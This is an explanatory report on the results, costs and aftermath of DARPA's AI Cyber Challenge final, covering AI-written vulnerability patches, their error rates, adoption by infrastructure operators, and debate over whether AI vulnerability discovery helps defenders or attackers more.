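Language models probably account for most of the 22 extra discoveries. The best evidence comes from FuzzingBrain, which used only models and ordinary parallel fuzzing but found several flaws that fuzzing alone missed. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where a model could read the code changes and write an input aimed at them.

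Model-written scripts also handled complicated input formats better. Triggering one flaw in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, required an input containing compressed data, which random changes usually make unreadable.

No system found certain flaws. Triggering two flaws in the network tool curl required inputs that had gone through encryption or similar calculations, which the models kept getting wrong. One PDFBox harness could reach six flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. Once a system triggered one of the hangs, it kept hitting it and could not reach the flaws behind it. A system could have patched that flaw and continued searching the patched version, but none did.

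No one produced a valid fix for seven of the Java flaws. Four were infinite loops, which are hard to repair because a program that hangs gives little sign of where the mistake is.

Many other failures had mundane causes:

- A flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux, caused a crash only when the same input ran twice. Systems that tried each input once threw away valid PoVs.
- A flaw in the video decoder dav1d required a different sanitizer from the usual one, and only Buttercup handled it.
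- Atlantis allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw. For one flaw in Wireshark, building the program took up most of that time, so Atlantis failed to fix a flaw that one of its own agents fixed in the later test.

Zhang and colleagues therefore think that a system using only ordinary methods could have reached the top three if it had been reliable. The scoring makes this plausible. The third-place team scored 210.7 points, which a system could earn by finding, patching and bundling about 18 to 24 flaws in the first half of the time allowed. Many of the flaws that fuzzing could find also came in the later phases, after Buttercup and RoboDuck had faltered. But the simpler tools did not have to run unattended for six days, and the patching agents received a working PoV for every flaw.

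The study was not independent. Many of its authors belong to Team Atlanta, others come from the institutions behind Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, and six work for Kudu Dynamics, which helped to organise the contest. The teams also reviewed the passages about their own systems. But the total scores match those that Carney presented at the ceremony, and the AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* includes the program that calculated them. The study's judgement that Team Atlanta best balanced research, engineering and strategy deserves more caution. The result for simpler tools is easier to trust because it does little to make the winner look good.

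### Patches that pass the checks but are wrong

Many of the simpler agents' patches were semantically incorrect. Claude Code's patches passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but people who read them found that 20 (38 percent) were wrong. The minimal agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, and 26 (46 percent) were wrong.

A patch for a flaw in Commons Compress, a Java library for handling archives, shows how this can happen. An archive can contain links to other files, and an attacker can make a link lead outside the folder where the user unpacks the archive. The library should reject such links. The patch instead changed relative links, which give a location in relation to the current folder, into absolute ones, which give the full path. This stopped the attack and passed the tests, but it also altered harmless links, which would break if the user later moved the folder.

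In the final, Team Atlanta's error rate was 16 percent and Trail of Bits' was 21 percent. The organisers checked the submitted patches by hand after the contest, according to Kim, Min and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems used extra checks, such as fuzzing the patched program.

These precautions probably helped, but the comparison favours the finalists. They mostly repaired flaws they had found, and they could hold back a doubtful patch, whereas the simpler agents had to attempt all 63. Shellphish got all its patches right but submitted only 11, so it may have worked on easier flaws.

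### Newer coding agents on the same flaws

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the repair test with ten combinations of coding tools and models available in February 2026. For each of the 63 flaws, every combination received the code, a working PoV and the crash report, and had up to three attempts. The 630 AI-written patches that researchers checked by hand came from this test.

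| Agent | Flaws properly fixed, out of 63 | Share of passing patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 33 | 62% |
| Weakest combination, 2026 | about 36 | about 60% |
| Best combination, 2026 | about 45 | about 80% |

The best combination, an ordinary coding tool with its default settings, fixed about as many flaws as all seven finalists had together, though it did not have to find them first. The improvement may be larger than the table shows, because the 2025 figure pools three runs and each newer combination ran only once. Even so, the best combination's error rate was roughly the same as Trail of Bits' in the final.

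The most common mistake, found in 55 of the 145 wrong patches, was changing the program's normal behavior. Another 38 treated the symptom, for example by enlarging a buffer when the error was in calculating its size. For a flaw based on one in Log4j, a Java logging library, the correct fix was to switch off a dangerous lookup feature, but many agents only restricted it to a list of approved protocols.

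Xu and colleagues at Texas A&M, one of the universities behind Fuzzing Brain, also found that Claude Code, a general coding agent, produced passing patches for 16 of 19 Java flaws from the contest, while the best specialised patching system did so for 13. The researchers used only automatic checks, so some patches may be wrong.

Xu and colleagues emphasise the design of the system, while Team Atlanta found that the choice of model made more difference than the choice of coding tool. The two studies seem to disagree, probably because Team Atlanta compared four fairly similar tools, whereas Xu and colleagues compared very different designs.

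Agents have improved further since February. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3 percent of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, a different set of flaws in C and C++ code. But this result does not show how many patches were correct, because each had to stop only one known PoV. The flaws were also already public, so the model may have remembered the official fixes. The retest on the contest's own flaws suggests that teams no longer need an elaborate patching system to match the finalists' repairs.

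### What the final cost

DARPA announced an average cost of about $152 per "competition task" and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay people for reporting flaws. Carney instead defined the $152 as the cost per successful submission, whether a PoV, a patch, a SARIF judgement or a bundle, so one repaired flaw could count as three successes.

Even by this definition, the figure looks too low. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, which would mean about 2,360 successes at $152 each. After removing duplicates, Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, correct and incorrect. DARPA probably counted duplicates as successes. If so, Lacrosse's 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw could make up half of the total.

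The cost of a correct patch is a more useful measure. The table divides each team's spending in the scored round by its number of correct patches, using figures from Zhang and colleagues:

| Team | Computing | Models | Total | Correct patches | Cost per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 31 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 19 | $2,100 |
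| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 20 | $1,600 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 14 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 11 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 3 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | 1 | $7,800 |

These costs include searches for flaws, even those that found nothing, but not salaries or the months of development. The teams spent more than three times as much on computing as on the models. Repairing a flaw that is already known can be much cheaper. The *PatchBench* test capped Codex's spending at $5 per task.

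## Have the systems made real software safer, and do they help defenders more than attackers?

The finalists have found and helped to fix real flaws in widely used software, but few power companies, hospitals or water utilities have adopted their systems. Whether such AI helps defenders more than attackers depends mostly on getting flaws fixed. During 2026, AI systems became able to find flaws much faster than people could check and install the fixes.

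### Use after the contest

After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered the finalists another $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important real software. Each team could earn up to $200,000, and up to $10,000 per project. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects by the time the offer ended in March 2026. The projects included Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis.

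The teams earned $830,000, or 59 percent of the money on offer. That is exactly $10,000 per flaw, so the limit may in practice have applied to each flaw rather than each project. Finding flaws probably wasn't what held the teams back, since their systems had found about 25 real ones in six days during the final, and working with maintainers takes longer.

The teams continued their work after the funding ended. Carney said that Team Atlanta had found flaws in several core Apache libraries and in U-Boot, a program that starts up many embedded devices. 42-b3yond-6ug found flaws in the Linux kernel that could have let hackers disable equipment common in critical infrastructure.

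Theori turned its work into a commercial product, Xint, which has found flaws in Python, three popular databases and the kernel that Apple uses in Macs and iPhones. DARPA also chose Xint's makers to examine messaging applications used in military communications, according to the company press release *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (Business Wire, 2026).

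Trail of Bits decided against selling Buttercup and works mostly on open-source packages. It also works with the US Department of Health and Human Services, ARPA-H's parent department, to search medical devices for flaws. Michael Brown, an engineer at the company, told Cybersecurity Dive that the project had fixed many vulnerabilities, though he gave no number. This is the closest any finalist has come to the hospital security that ARPA-H paid for. But Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system, because device makers usually supply firmware as machine code and the contest systems read source code. The contest probably helped more through the experience it gave the team than through the software it produced.

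Other operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to sign up, although DARPA briefed their industry councils and introduced them to the teams. By May 2026 Theori had agreements with fewer than five operators. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, said some did not understand how the technology would work on their equipment, and others thought their own security staff were enough. Some wanted the technology but could not get permission, which he called the biggest obstacle.

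Carney responds that these operators still benefit because their suppliers build open-source packages into the equipment. But they benefit only after the supplier issues an update and the operator installs it.

### The case for defenders

Defenders can search code before they release it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), an account of the company's work with open-source projects, reports that the company's researchers found five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and that developers fixed three of them within days of introducing them. Organisations can also search their own systems. Muncaster's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (2026) reports that UK government departments found more than 400 vulnerabilities in a series of events with frontier models.

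This advantage is weaker for old code, which attackers can search as easily as defenders can. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's general coding agent to find a Linux flaw that had gone unnoticed for 23 years. Open-source developers also work in public, so attackers can examine each change as soon as it is posted.

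Carney puts more emphasis on repair. Infrastructure operators run heavily customised equipment and often struggle to test patches, while the contest systems had to check every patch they wrote. He told Cybersecurity Dive that he spends much of his conversation with operators on this ability. It could shorten the time between the report of a flaw and its fix, but only where the system has a working test version of the software, which may not exist for a 20-year-old controller in a water plant. Automatic checks also miss some bad patches, as they did in the final.

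Anyone can download the finalists' systems for free, including volunteers and small utilities that could not afford to hire a security firm. Attackers can download them too, but the systems stop at a crash in a test harness, well short of a working attack.

Early in 2026 the leading models still had the same limitation. Anthropic wrote that its Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. A month later the company had a model without this limitation, Claude Mythos Preview.

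### The case for attackers

Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, argues that tools that help security professionals could also give attackers an advantage if the attackers get the same data.

The results are less equal, because a fix protects everyone who installs it, while each attacker has to find a flaw that still works. For example, two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a 2026 contest in which researchers demonstrate new attacks, Mozilla fixed a flaw in its Firefox browser that OpenAI had found. Five of the six entrants who had planned to attack Firefox withdrew, and nobody succeeded against it. Several entrants had presumably found the same flaw independently. If such overlap is common, fixing one flaw often blocks several attackers' plans, but attackers may also already know about many of the flaws defenders find.

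In practice an attacker often needs several holes, which weakens the argument that a defender has to close every hole while an attacker needs only one. In spring 2026, for example, Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that lets someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. An attacker must first get onto the machine some other way, as Spencer McIntyre of the security company Rapid7 pointed out, so closing either hole stops the attack.

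Copy Fail also shows the danger of late patching. Theori's Xint found the flaw, which had been in Linux since 2017, and Theori reported it to the kernel's security team on 23 March. The University of Toronto's notice *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) credits a Theori researcher working with AI-assisted analysis, so the discovery was not fully automatic. The major Linux distributions had patches ready before Theori published the flaw and a working exploit in late April. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within five days, according to CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop*. By then hundreds of other exploits had appeared, most apparently AI-written copies of Theori's.

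A finalist's technology removed a serious flaw from Linux, but the disclosure gave attackers an exploit to use against anyone who had not yet updated. Theori could have withheld the exploit for longer, though attackers can often work out a flaw from the patch. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck complained that the AI-written announcement gave too little technical detail and made extra work for the people assessing the danger.

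Fast patching cannot prevent attacks that begin before a patch exists. According to *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), the security company Mandiant estimated in 2026 that attackers began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch was released. The average excludes the many flaws that nobody ever exploits, and a few flaws that attackers used in secret for months could make it much earlier. Still, it is a reason to worry and an equally strong reason to find flaws before software is released.

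Security leaders Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos expect attackers to benefit most over the next two years. They argued in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. Their forecast is about a transition, and defenders could still have an advantage over attackers once they have worked through the backlog of old flaws.

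### What the newest models can do

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws in the next version of Firefox, so the result matters most for people who put off updates.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public to give defenders a head start. It gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. On its *Project Glasswing* page, Anthropic promises up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Anthropic says the model had already found thousands of zero-days.

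The head start looks short. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reported that by August 2026 researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper models. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped to find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects, according to TechSpot (2026). In December, Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Beating a range takes much more than finding a flaw in a single program.

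The largest published search so far is OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel in October 2026. An unreleased model looked for flaws that let a user with limited access take full control of a computer. It confirmed 948 by building working exploits, and wrote a patch for each. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* gives the cost of model use as $1.2 million. That is about $1,280 per flaw, which Kovacs (2026) also reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*.

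Three months earlier, a run with GPT-5.6 Sol had found 166 such flaws for about $514,000, or $3,090 each, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). So the cost per flaw fell by more than half, even though developers spent those months fixing the kernel.

Repair was much slower. Radar Digital gives the position at the end of ten days of searching and analysis:

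| Status | Flaws | Share of 948 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix already in the kernel | 61 | 6% |
| Patch in preparation | 43 | 5% |
| Under public discussion | 299 | 32% |
| None of these | 545 | 57% |

Ten days is a short time, and OpenAI describes the maintainers as moving quickly. Linux developers had found and fixed some of the 61 flaws independently, so not all of the fixes are OpenAI patches that maintainers accepted. The public discussion of the 299 flaws is also a risk, because attackers can read it too. A fix in the kernel's source code only protects users after Linux distributions pass it on and users install it.

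### The load on maintainers

For years, each new version of the Linux kernel came with about 500 publicly listed vulnerabilities. That rose to about 1,200 with version 7.0 and almost 2,000 with version 7.2, according to a chart by the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* describes the developers as overwhelmed. TechSpot, however, describes the same numbers as vulnerabilities fixed. On that reading, the developers are fixing four times as many flaws per version as before, which adds to their workload but benefits anyone who keeps Linux up to date. A small library with two volunteers could not increase its number of fixes that much.

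False reports add to maintainers' work. *Patch the Planet* is also the name of a project that OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits, the contest's runner-up, to spare maintainers this work. Trail of Bits engineers check every finding by hand before passing it on, because even the best models produce many false alarms. They reproduce the evidence, remove duplicates, reassess how serious the flaw is and help write the patch. By June 2026 they had found hundreds of security issues in 19 projects, and maintainers had accepted dozens of patches.

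Doing this for 19 projects took the company's entire security research staff, and more than 1,000 projects use OSS-Fuzz. Czarniak sees the same shortage inside companies, where models produce findings faster than engineers can review them. He recommends saving intensive AI searches for important code where a crash can prove that a flaw is real. The contest also used crashes as proof, but that test misses many flaws typical of business software.

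Reviewers are also needed because many AI-written patches are wrong. The best evidence from outside the contest is *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, which makes a password manager. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious flaws from spring 2026, including Copy Fail. They had the models make a single attempt, make repeated attempts with a checking tool, or explore freely, and they varied how complete and accurate the instructions were.

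A patch succeeded only if it closed every known route to the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that highly automated repair was more likely to change a program's behaviour, add a flaw or hide one than to fix the problem.

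That is much worse than the result of Team Atlanta's retest of the contest flaws, in which about 80 percent of the best agent's passing patches were correct. The 1Password researchers chose flaws whose official fixes touched several parts of the code, and some of their instructions contained errors. The two models also graded the patches, and people reviewed cases where the models disagreed. The result is best read as a warning about hard repairs. But even Team Atlanta's lower error rate would be a problem at scale. If 20 percent of OpenAI's 948 kernel patches were wrong, maintainers would have to spot about 190 bad ones.

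### Have general models overtaken the contest systems?

The finalists were not very impressed by Mythos Preview. "This is the world that we've been living in for a while now," Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive. They argued that their own systems do a similar job for much less money. Trent Brunson, director of research and development at Trail of Bits, compared using Claude to eating at an expensive restaurant with no prices on the menu. He said a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 without realising it and get only minor bugs in return.

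Both companies have an interest in saying so, since Theori sells Xint and Trail of Bits sells its engineers' time. The claim also needs qualifying, because running the contest systems means paying the same AI companies for model use, although the systems can use cheaper models and ordinary fuzzing for much of the work. Mythos Preview cost Glasswing participants $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $125 per million written, so avoiding unnecessary calls to such a model saves a significant amount of money.

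The available cost figures do not clearly favour the finalists. Team Atlanta spent about $3,300 per correct patch in the final, and OpenAI spent about $1,280 per kernel flaw. But OpenAI searched one very large program with many undiscovered flaws, counted its patches before maintainers had reviewed them, and left out staff costs. Team Atlanta's system had to handle 24 projects within a time limit, using models from 2025. A fair comparison would give both kinds of system the same code and the same budget.

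For repair alone, general tools had caught up by Team Atlanta's retest in February 2026. Trail of Bits' choices suggest that the same is happening with discovery. Within weeks of Brunson's remarks, the company was using OpenAI's coding agent Codex and a security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for *Patch the Planet*. Its engineers had the model build a complete fuzzing setup, with dozens of entry points into the code, in less than a day. They estimated that doing this by hand would have taken them at least several weeks. A general model can now build much of what the contest teams spent two years engineering.

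The overall design has lasted better. OpenAI's kernel search used separate groups of agents to pick out suspicious code and analyse it, then confirmed each flaw by running the code and wrote a patch. RoboDuck and Atlantis followed much the same steps in the 2025 final.
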